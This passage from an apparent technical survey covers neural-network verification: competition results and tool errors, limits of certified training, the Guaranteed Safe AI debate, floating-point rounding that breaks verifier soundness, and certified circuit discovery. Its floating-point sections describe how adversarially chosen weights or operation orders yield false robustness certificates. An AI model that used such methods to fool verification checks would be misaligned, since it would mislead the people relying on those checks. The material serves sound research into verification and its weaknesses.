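The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard queries are to prove. VGG-16 has about two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tool proved every VGG-16 query. Some of those queries let only one pixel change, whereas the transformer benchmark excluded queries that a simple method could prove. The percentages therefore apply to the selected queries and can't be used to estimate what share of practical problems is solvable.

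One benchmark consists of networks built from 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much like the networks in the hardness proof. Four tools settled all 100 of its queries. A hundred variables allow about 10^30 combinations, so the tools must have ruled out nearly all of them in large groups. Random formulas of this size are usually easy for modern solvers.

Some of the tools also gave wrong answers. One early prototype made 955 errors, many of which its developer blames on a late bug. Among the other tools, Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, and one or two each for three others, including α,β-CROWN. Five tools had none. A tool loses 150 points for an incorrect answer and gains 10 for a correct one.

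A tool with no recorded errors in the competition may still be unsound, because the correct answer is often unknown. The organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input that produces it, but they can't check a claimed proof in the same way. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, while the next best tool proved 123. Since the proposers had already removed most queries with a known counterexample, a program that always output "proved" would also have received full marks there. SobolBox never proves anything, as its developer acknowledges. It samples the network, looks for extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. It still answered all 60 queries correctly on a benchmark of aircraft-taxiing networks.

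The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 queries with no recorded errors. Its two developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly using the language model Claude Opus 4.8.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to bound because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and softmax uses exponentials. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their developers replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They classify about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN produced 123 proofs that a picture keeps its label if no colour value changes by more than 1/255.

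For text, the competition's largest benchmark starts with sentences from two tasks, recognising medical questions and recognising when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers. For each sentence, the proposers generated variants with typing errors, changed words or different phrasing, and drew the smallest box containing their points. The specification requires a small network with 128 hidden units to give every point in the box the same label. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for the other 662.

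These results are hard to interpret as claims about sentences. Only countably many sentences exist, so most points in a box correspond to no sentence, and a violation may be one of those points. A proof covers the variants that the proposers generated, but another paraphrase may lie outside the box. The proofs also don't cover errors in the language model that produces the numbers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to complete language models, BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). The method checks whether the predicted label or next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input tokens change slightly. However, it multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor chosen by comparing the results with random samples and attacks. A factor of 1.5 led to some false certificates. With a factor of 2, there were none in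 450 checks, but the share of inputs certified at a radius of 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%. This is good evidence that the certificates are usually right, but it isn't a proof, since another input could need a larger factor.

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and even a strict proof of this kind would cover only one short text and the inputs very near it. None of these results comes close to a guarantee about everything a chatbot might write.

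### Functions that are easy to certify

Whether a cheap method can prove a property depends on how the network computes its function. The tent function on [0, 1] also equals

0.5 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x).

On the right half of the domain, intervals give exactly [0, 0.5] for this version, compared with [−0.5, 1] for the original.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) proves that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded domain, and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network for which interval arithmetic gives a lower bound within δ of the minimum of f and an upper bound within δ of its maximum on every box inside the domain. So requiring a proof by interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, doesn't exclude any continuous function from approximation. As with the ordinary universal approximation theorem, the network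 may be enormous and training may not find it. Wang et al. (2022) extended the result to other kinds of units, but their construction is exponential in the size of the domain.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), Mirman, Baader and Vechev also proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. The two theorems are compatible, because for every function and tolerance there is a network that intervals can handle, but no single network suits every specification. The paper's result for networks with one hidden layer is stronger, because for any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, at distance 2 from each other, that no such network can classify in a way that intervals can prove robust at that radius.

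*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader and co-authors, 2024) extends this question to tighter relaxations that treat one unit at a time, including the tightest possible, which uses the full triangle between the lines described above. With a single input variable, better relaxations can analyse more functions exactly. With several variables, some simple functions that are convex and never decreasing have no ReLU network that any of these relaxations can analyse exactly. One such function is the larger of two numbers, so the bound of 1.5 in the earlier example was not just the result of a poorly chosen formula. Mao, Zhang and Vechev later showed that relaxations which consider several units together can bound this function exactly, but can still fail badly on others without further splitting or changes to the network.

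These limits concern a single pass without splitting, and they concern exact bounds. Neither theorem prevents a network from satisfying a specification with a margin and a verifier from proving it by cases. But case-splitting takes time, and developers who want proofs currently accept worse classifiers. Ladner and colleagues report on six image classifiers whose training aimed at easy certification:

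| Pictures and allowed change per colour value | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wider network | 57.7% | 34.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wider network | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Ordinary networks get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures right. Part of the gap between the two columns comes from the verifier. For the wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, α,β-CROWN hit its limit of 1,000 seconds per picture on 14% of the pictures, so the share that is actually robust could be from about 60% to 75%. That network classifies ordinary pictures more accurately than the narrower one, but we can prove less about it.

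### Small regions and whole operating ranges

Most of these proofs are local, and the regions they cover can be very small. In a benchmark for indoor robots, each specification requires a classifier to recognise an object correctly while the camera moves by on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The best tools proved 93 of 100 specifications.

Combining local proofs to cover all pictures is impractical. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. A local proof that lets each value change by up to 2/255 in either direction covers a box containing at most about one part in 10^5543 of the space of possible pictures. Most of that space is noise that no camera will produce, but a new photograph of a different dog will also lie outside every box around the existing photographs.

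A set of local proofs does support a probabilistic guarantee. If the 10,000 test pictures are a random sample, the 66.0% in the table estimates, to within about one percentage point, the chance that the network is right and provably robust on a new picture from the same source. This estimate accounts for every small change an attacker might make to a picture, which testing on the original pictures alone can't do. If there is time, an operator can also run the verifier on each new picture as it arrives and refuse to act on any the verifier can't certify.

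A classifier that uses more than one label can't be this robust at every input. If it labels some pictures "cat" and others "dog", we can change a cat picture into a dog picture in tiny steps, and the label must change at one of them. A global specification therefore has to make an exception near the boundary between labels, for example for pictures on which the network isn't confident. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) is a recent attempt to verify global robustness.

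Proofs over a whole operating range are feasible when the network has few inputs. The ACAS Xu boxes cover large parts of the range of distances, angles and speeds. Another benchmark in the competition covers every state of a simulated control system, within fixed limits on each variable. Each network combines a controller, a model of the system's motion and a safety certificate, which marks some states as safe. A verifier must prove that every marked state satisfies the safety constraints and that the system never moves in one step from a marked state to an unmarked one. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely. These networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 12 queries, proving six and refuting six.

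### From a specification to safe behaviour

A network can satisfy every specification proved for it and still fail at its task. The ACAS Xu properties concern one piece of advice at a time, but a drone receives new advice every second or so as both aircraft move. Sasaki and colleagues (2026), reporting on a separate competition for control systems, distinguish such "open-loop" specifications from those about how the whole system behaves over time.

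Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Even so, they found starting positions from which the aircraft collide. The earlier proofs were correct, but the absence of collisions was not one of the ten properties.

This example is relevant to a dispute over whether similar proofs could make general-purpose AI safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and co-authors, proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish only that the probability of harm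 is below some limit.

They argue mainly that tests can't rule out rare failures, which may be catastrophic if the system is powerful enough. They also note that engineers in other fields already use mathematical models to show that a design is safe before anyone depends on it.

The framework lets a powerful AI system design a small controller or program for a particular task and supply a proof with it, without requiring a proof about every output of a huge network. A simple program could then check the proof, so nobody would need to trust the system that wrote it. This makes the problem much easier, because the AI system can choose a controller that is easy to verify, and checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one.

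Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification will not give us strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the model of the world does. Some of the most feared threats, such as engineered diseases, depend on biology that nobody can model accurately enough. Even a perfect model would need precise data about the world's present state, which we can't collect. Dickson also doubts that AI will improve such models substantially before the dangerous systems arrive.

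Ammann (2025) answers this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that supporters never claimed certainty about the world, since the guarantee is explicitly relative to a model. The model can also be conservative. To show that a bridge is safe, an engineer assumes a load heavier than any that is likely to occur, rather than predicting the movement of every car.

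Cautious assumptions work well when we know what to bound. We can bound the speed of an intruding aircraft without predicting its route, and a proof that covers every possible route up to that speed would be much stronger than Bak and Tran's analysis of straight flight. The corresponding bound for a chatbot's influence on millions of readers is less clear. If we assume people might respond to a text in any way, we can't prove that any text is safe, so we have to exclude some responses and justify excluding them.

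Dickson's doubt that AI can help seems less justified for building the verifier than for building the world model. Vibecheck is evidence that a language model can already write most of a competitive verifier, and the competition could test that verifier on thousands of precisely stated queries. No comparable test exists for a model of how society reacts to a new technology. Verification therefore seems much more promising for tasks such as flying a drone or controlling a power grid, where physics supplies most of the world model, than for an assistant that may receive any request.

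## Whether a proof holds for the deployed network

The proofs about ACAS Xu and image classifiers mostly concern networks that take real numbers as input and calculate exactly. A deployed network has only finitely many possible inputs, and it rounds the result of almost every addition and multiplication. The restriction on inputs doesn't invalidate a proof, because a proof about every real number in a box also covers the ones a computer can store. But rounding makes the deployed network a different function from the one in the proof.

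### How rounding changes the output

Most networks use floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number as a sign, a fixed number of binary digits and a power of two. Single precision takes 32 bits and keeps 24 significant binary digits, while double precision takes 64 bits and keeps 53. The gaps between the numbers that can be stored grow as the numbers get larger, so double precision can store 2^53 and 2^53 + 2 but not 2^53 + 1.

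As a result, the order of additions matters. Suppose a computer works in double precision and rounds any number it can't store down to the next one it can. If it calculates 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right, the first sum rounds down to 2^53 and the result is 0. If it calculates 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, the result is 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives this example and another in which 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in single precision but 1 in double.

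Networks add up long lists of numbers, and even ten numbers can be added two at a time in 34,459,425 ways. The developer often doesn't control the order. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes at once. It can also change from one run to the next.

Even a tiny rounding error can make a proved property false. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, discuss a small network that returns the smaller of two numbers:

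½ [ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)].

In exact arithmetic, the output is positive whenever both inputs are positive. In single precision, with the usual rounding to the nearest number, this fails at x = 1 and y = 2^(−30). Both x + y and x − y round to 1, so the output is 0.

The error here is less than a billionth, but large weights can magnify such errors. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example (1/δ) × (1 + δ − 1), which equals 1 for every nonzero δ. With δ = 2^(−30) in single precision, 1 + δ rounds to 1, so the computer returns 0.

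### Bounding the exact output is not enough

*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, defines a separate verification problem for deployed networks. In this problem, r(x; θ, E) is the output on input x of a network with weights θ in an environment E, which includes the number format, rounding rule, hardware, software and order of operations. If the order can vary between runs, r(x; θ, E) is the set of all possible outputs. The problem is to prove that every output in this set meets the specification for every storable input in the domain.

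A verifier can be sound for the exact network and still give wrong answers to this problem. The paper proves this for interval arithmetic using only sums of constants, and the example with 2^53 shows why. Sound interval arithmetic rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the interval always contains the exact value. If a verifier evaluates 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 from left to right, it gets the interval [1, 1]. This contains the exact value, 1, but not the 0 that a computer returns if it adds 1 to 2^53 first.

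If the verifier had used that other order, it would have placed 2^53 + 1 between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, and the final interval would have been [0, 2], which contains both results. In general, interval arithmetic is sound for the deployed network if it follows the same order, precision and rounding rule as the network. But the paper proves that if the environment allows every order, the interval misses a possible output for some inputs and some choices of order. Verifiers that use linear relaxation have the same weakness, because their bounds reduce to interval arithmetic when they add constants.

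A verifier could try to find and use the order that gives the lowest result. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest, or by absolute value, doesn't always produce that order. An earlier paper showed that a similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, is NP-hard, and Szász and his co-authors suspect that this one is too.

They also tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, which is part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. They built image classifiers whose behaviour depends on the computing environment. All ten configurations failed the test on numerical precision. Of the three tests on the order of operations, all ten passed the easiest, four passed the middle one, and none passed the hardest. The paper attributes the four passes on the middle test to luck.

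These failures don't contradict the verifiers' soundness proofs, which concern only the exact network. In the hardest test, the altered behaviour appeared in none of the eight environments tried. It is still possible, though, so a guarantee about every possible execution would have to cover it. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found inputs that refute a complete verifier's claims about a trained network.

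### Fixing the arithmetic

One remedy is to fix the order of operations. If the deployed network always adds in the same known order, a verifier can compute its bounds in that order, with the same precision and rounding rule, which restores soundness for the deployed network. However, the developer has to know every numerical detail of the environment, and the proof may no longer apply if the hardware, library or batch size changes.

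Another is fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a whole multiple of a fixed unit, such as 2^(−16). Adding such numbers is integer addition, so the order doesn't matter as long as all the totals stay within range. Multiplication still requires rounding, but each product is off by at most half a unit. A sum of 1,000 products is off by at most 1,000 × 2^(−17), or about 0.008, and a verifier can widen its bounds by this much. *No Soundness in the Real World* mentions fixed-point arithmetic as a way to verify deployed networks soundly.

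Fixed-point arithmetic covers a smaller range of numbers than floating-point. With 32 bits and a unit of 2^(−16), no number can exceed about 32,768, and anything much smaller than the unit rounds to zero. Converting an existing network also changes its weights slightly, so a proof about the original network needs a margin for that change as well.

### Leaving a margin for rounding

A third remedy is to keep the arithmetic unchanged and prove the specification with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. If a verifier proves that the exact output never exceeds 0.5, and rounding changes it by at most 0.01, then the computed output never exceeds 0.51. The resulting guarantee covers the deployed network but is slightly weaker, and specifications without such a margin remain unproved.

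Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, works this out for classifiers. Let m be the difference between the score of the chosen label and that of a rival label for an input x. In exact arithmetic, the rival can't win anywhere within a distance ε of x if

m > Lε,

where L bounds the steepness of the difference.

We can't apply this rule directly to the computed scores, because rounding can make a gradually changing function jump. For example, (x + 2^23) − 2^23 equals x in exact arithmetic. In single precision, with x between 0 and 1, it returns 0 if x is at most 0.5 and 1 if x is larger. The computed function still has a maximum steepness, because it has finitely many inputs, but that maximum is 2^24, or about 17 million, instead of 1.

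Murray therefore uses L for the exact network and allows for rounding separately. Let E₁ be a bound on the rounding error in m at x itself, and E₂ a bound that holds everywhere within ε of x. If the computed difference at x is greater than

Lε + E₁ + E₂,

the deployed network gives the same label to every storable input within that distance. For instance, if the computed difference is 0.5, L is 1 and ε is 0.3, the certificate holds as long as E₁ + E₂ is less than 0.2. The program must also check that no number grows too large to store.

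The bounds E₁ and E₂ come from adding up the worst-case error at each layer. A weighted sum of n numbers is off by at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of the absolute values of its terms, plus a tiny extra term for numbers close to zero. Here u is 2^(−24) in single precision and 2^(−11) in half precision, a 16-bit format. For 784 pixels, the factor (1 + u)^n − 1 is about 0.005% in single precision and 47% in half precision. The bound holds for every order of addition, so verification doesn't depend on the order used. But in half precision the errors build up so much over several layers that Murray finds certification infeasible.

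In single precision, the margin eliminates few certificates on most of the models Murray tested. The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 images, and measuring the network's rounding errors in advance recovers most of it. The method assumes that the computer evaluates the activation functions without rounding, which is true of ReLU but not of sigmoid or tanh. A proof assistant has checked the theorems, but the program that issues the certificates is a separate, unverified implementation.

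To see how much rounding matters in practice, Murray also searched for false certificates from a verified program that assumes exact arithmetic. For three image classifiers trained in the ordinary way, the search found no certified test picture with a differently labelled picture within the usual distance. It found false certificates for other inputs, but only at distances of about 0.000002 or less.

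Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors became about a million times larger. The altered MNIST classifier still got 98.33% of test pictures right, compared with 98.40% before, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 pictures. The search refuted 24 of these certificates. For the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. So rounding seems to be a small risk for networks that developers train themselves and run in single precision. The risk is much larger if the weights come from someone who might want to mislead the verifier.

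A more direct approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. This removes the gap between the exact function and the one the program computes, but it is currently very slow. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for several tools on 912 tasks. The best tool that gave no wrong answers settled 162 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Another tool gave 371 right answers and 121 wrong ones.

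### What floating-point networks can represent

Finite precision also changes which functions networks can represent. With exact arithmetic, the universal approximation theorem requires a continuous target and a positive tolerance. On a finite set of inputs, neither condition is necessary, but it isn't obvious that a network can still produce the right outputs when it rounds at every step.

Park and colleagues proved the first such results in 2024, for ReLU units and for step units, which output 0 or 1. They proved that, under mild conditions on the inputs, a network can reproduce any n input-output pairs with a number of parameters proportional to n. They also proved that a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded box to within any ε > 0, plus the unavoidable error of rounding the true value to a storable number. They assume rounding to the nearest number and addition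 from left to right. The standard 16-, 32- and 64-bit formats meet their conditions on the number format.

Hwang and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2025. For any function, continuous or not, there is a floating-point network that returns the function's value, rounded to a storable number, at every storable input between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic also finds the network's exact smallest and largest outputs on every box within this domain. As the previous section explained, such exact bounds are impossible for exact ReLU networks, even when the function is as simple as the larger of two numbers.

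The theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions, assuming the computer rounds their outputs correctly and adds from left to right. It implies that for any robust floating-point classifier, there is a neural network that makes the same predictions and can be proved robust with interval arithmetic.

The proof first builds networks that detect whether an input is above or below a threshold, then combines them to detect whether an input lies in a given box or an arbitrary set. For each storable output value, one part of the final network detects where the target is at least that large and adds the difference between that value and the next smaller one. These differences add up to the required value at every input.

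The theorem even holds for networks whose units return their input unchanged. In exact arithmetic, such a network can only compute a linear function plus a constant. But when the computer rounds, additions alone can produce a jump, as in (x + 2^23) − 2^23. The proof uses such jumps to build its detectors.

The networks in this proof can be extremely large. Single precision has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1, which are the endpoints of about 2.3 × 10^18 intervals. Even with one input variable, the construction can require a separate detector for each interval. Rounding does not prevent provable robustness, but as with the exact version of the theorem, training may not find a network that achieves it.

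*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) extends the results on representation to any fixed order of addition and to units with small errors. Four layers are enough for most common units. Cosine units are an exception, because on a wide enough domain no network of them can distinguish 0 from the smallest positive floating-point number. The paper proves that a suitable network exists for each order of addition, but not that a single network gives the right outputs in every order.

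### Checking every storable input

Such questions are decidable over a finite domain because a program can try every input (see the section on hardness). If the order of operations varies, the program must also try every order.

Checking every input is practical for a function of one single-precision variable. Single precision has 2^32 bit patterns, so at a million evaluations per second this takes about 72 minutes. Researchers have measured the accuracy of library functions such as exp and tanh in this way. For a function of two variables, checking every pair of inputs at the same rate would take about 585,000 years.

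Testing every possible combination of the ACAS Xu networks' five inputs would take more than 10^31 years at a billion evaluations per second. Verifiers proved properties of these networks, assuming exact arithmetic, in minutes or hours. With enough margin for rounding error, such a proof is also a practical way to cover the finitely many inputs that the deployed network can receive.

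## Proofs that an explanation holds over a whole region

The proofs so far concern a network's outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights and internal values to work out how it computes those outputs. They often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that supposedly accounts for a particular behaviour. They usually test a circuit by disabling all the other components and comparing the output with the full network's on sample inputs.

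This test can miss errors between the sampled points. In the first section, three extra ReLU units added a narrow spike to the tent function. Suppose someone proposes that only the two original units matter. Setting the other three to zero doesn't change the output at any of the 101 tested points, but at x = 0.305 the full network returns 1.305 and the proposed circuit returns 0.305.

### Running a circuit beside its network

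*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to rule out such gaps. It calls a circuit input-robust if, with the disabled components held at fixed values such as zero, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's output at every input in a region. The region consists of small boxes around a few chosen inputs, so it contains uncountably many points.

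A verifier normally checks one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one network, which feeds the same input to both and returns both outputs. An ordinary verifier, in this case α,β-CROWN, can then check whether the difference between the outputs stays within the specified limit.

The shared input makes the proof much easier. On the interval [0.4, 1], the network with the spike and its two-unit circuit both have outputs between 0 and 0.5. From these ranges alone, we could conclude only that they differ by at most 0.5. But if we follow both expressions in terms of the same x, the three extra units contribute

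500 [(x − 0.303) − 2(x − 0.305) + (x − 0.307)] = 0,

so the circuit is exact at every point of the interval. On [0, 1], the same check would find the violation at 0.305.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and go through its components from the last layer to the first. They drop a component if the circuit still passes the test without it. They ran this search in two versions. The sampling version tests each candidate on three inputs, and the certified version asks the verifier about a box around each of the three. These were the settings:

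| Data | Network | Components | Allowed change per input value | Tolerance δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Residual network (some connections skip layers) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 |
| MNIST digits | Fully connected network | 34 units | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | Convolutional network | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| TaxiNet runway images | Convolutional network | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 |

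A filter is a small pattern detector that a network applies at every position in an image. For the first three networks, the tolerance limits how much the score of the correct class can differ. TaxiNet returns a single number for controlling a taxiing aircraft, and the tolerance applies to that number.

The verifier then checked the circuits from both searches over the boxes:

| Data | Sampled circuits that held | Certified circuits that held | Mean size, sampled | Mean size, certified | Mean time, sampled | Mean time, certified |
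|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The certified circuits reach 100% by construction, because the search drops a component only if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit still works. The percentages for sampled circuits leave out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. They also come from a weak form of sampling. A search that tested hundreds of points in each box, or deliberately looked for violations, would probably find better circuits in far less than the 50 minutes that certification took on CIFAR-10, but it would still give no guarantee.

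Larger regions require larger circuits. When each MNIST pixel may change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled circuits holds over the whole region, and the certified ones contain 28.8 of the 34 units on average. For TaxiNet with a change of 0.01, the certified circuits contain 7.9 of the 8 filters. Circuits that include nearly the whole network explain very little about it.

The tolerance also matters, because a circuit can pass the test and still choose a different label. The test limits the change in only one class's score. Hadad and colleagues therefore tried another test on MNIST, in which the winning class had to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Sampled circuits averaged 5.2 units, compared with 12.0 for certified circuits, and passed this test over the whole region 73% of the time.

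### Values for the disabled components

Setting a component to zero can give it a value it never has in normal use, and the circuit may then pass or fail for reasons unrelated to how the network works. Researchers sometimes use the component's average value instead, but other values could still give a different result.

Hadad and colleagues call a circuit patching-robust if, with its input fixed, it passes for all the values the disabled components would take on other inputs in the region. To check this, they give the combined network two inputs, one fixed and one that varies over the region. The full network processes the varying input and supplies the disabled components' values to the circuit, which processes the fixed input.

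Over the whole range, circuits found with zeros held in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the dataset, and those found with averages held in 33% to 63%. Certified circuits again held in every case and were of similar size, but the CIFAR-10 comparison leaves out 31% of cases because the verifier ran out of time.

This test is too easy to pass when the region is small. If the region shrinks to a single point, the disabled components keep the values they have in the full network, and even an empty circuit passes. On MNIST, the average size of a certified circuit rises from 11.3 units at a radius of 0.005 to 23.2 at 0.05. A small patching-robust circuit is therefore weak evidence that the other components don't matter, unless the region is large enough to change their values substantially.

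### Four grades of minimality

People generally find small circuits easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six components and two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂:

- v₁ returns x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both return x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both return x₁ XOR x₂.
- v₆ returns x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0.

The network combines all six by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output is always x₂. A circuit works here if it also returns x₂ for all four possible inputs.

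| Grade | Condition on a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks it | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit of all six components is only quasi-minimal, since removing v₁ changes the output but removing v₆ doesn't. (The circuit v₁ to v₅ is locally minimal, because removing any one of its components breaks it, although Hadad and colleagues use it as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal.) The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ breaks if we remove any one component, but it still works if we remove v₂ and v₃ together.

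The higher grades take more checks. To find a quasi-minimal circuit, we can put the components in a row and use binary search to find a point where removing one more from the front breaks the circuit. This takes about seven checks for 72 filters. A single pass through the components takes 72 checks. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality but can take 2,628 checks.

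A single pass is enough for subset-minimality if adding components never breaks a working circuit. The XOR network lacks this property, because v₁ works alone but fails when v₂ is added. Hadad and colleagues call the property monotonicity and prove that it holds if a circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region contains the input region, and the components' values can be combined freely. The last condition means that if one input in the patching region gives one group of components certain values, and another input gives another group certain values, then a single input must produce both sets of values.

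That condition is strict, and even the tent function's network does not meet it on [0, 1]. Its first unit can return 0.2 and its second can return 0.3, but not for the same x, because the first returns 0.2 only at x = 0.2, where the second returns 0. Larger networks also have units that depend on shared inputs, so this theorem will often not apply to them.

Monotonicity also makes it possible to bound how far a circuit is from the smallest possible size. If removing a group of components breaks the full network, every working circuit must contain at least one member of that group. The size of the smallest set with a member from each such group is therefore a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. If that set itself works, it is a smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues tried this on the MNIST network with the 6,579 groups of up to three units. Some circuits from the single pass were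 as small as the limit.

Finding a smallest circuit is hard in general, even for one input. Suppose five hidden units contribute 5, −3, 8, −2 and 4 to the output, and we want to disable some of them without changing the output. The contributions of the disabled units must add up to zero, so we can only disable the three that contribute 5, −3 and −2. With many units, deciding whether such a group exists is NP-complete.

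Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in 2025 that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers. Many stay intractable even if we accept a circuit that is only approximately the smallest. The theorems rely on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP and, like the hardness results for verification, concern only the worst case. Some weaker goals are feasible, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit with the binary search that the three introduced. But that search is fast only if each check is fast, and a check over a continuous region is a verification problem, which can take exponential time.

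### What the components mean

A certified circuit is a list of components with a proof about their joint output. The proof doesn't describe what the components do, which people usually also want to know.

The XOR network has five subset-minimal circuits. One is v₁ alone, and the other four combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. All five return x₂ on every possible input. We would say that the network copies x₂ if we looked only at v₁, but that it mixes x₁ into x₂ and then cancels x₁ out if we looked only at v₂ and v₄. The full network contains the parts for both, so we can't choose between these descriptions by proving that a circuit agrees with the network on the whole domain.

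Interpreting a component of an image classifier leaves even more room for error. In one CIFAR-10 picture of a bird, Hadad and colleagues found a first-layer filter that the certified circuit contained and the sampled one lacked. They compared the picture with a slightly altered copy. Much of the alteration was below the bird, and this filter responded positively there, unlike the three first-layer filters that both circuits shared. They suggest that the filter may stabilise the signal in that area. This is a reasonable guess from a single picture, but the certificate would be just as valid if the guess were wrong. (The earlier example of the frog that snaps at flies raises a similar problem.)

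### Using an explanation in a proof

We can test a description of how a network works by trying to use it in a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 small transformers they trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so a program can try them all. The transformers were right on 99.92% of sequences on average.

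Each transformer appears to find the largest number mainly through its single attention step. This step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller integer, so 50 gets over 200,000 times as much weight as 40. It then copies the number with the most weight. The copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

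Gross and colleagues wrote programs that use parts of this explanation to calculate a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy. They proved that the bound is valid for every transformer of this design, whatever its weights. Where a program has no explanation for part of the transformer's calculation, it assumes the worst case for that part. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations its program performs.

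| Method | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2^47, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2^25, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2^21, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without an averaging step | 2^21, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average of signals from the individual numbers, so the result for a mixed sequence lies between the results for simpler ones. For example, the sequence 12, 50, 7, 30 has maximum 50 and last number 30. The transformer is right on this sequence if it is right on all sequences that end in 30 and otherwise contain only 50s and 12s, only 50s and 7s, or only 50s and 30s, with at least one 50 in each. This method reduces the work by a factor of about four million, but the proved accuracy drops by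 more than four percentage points.

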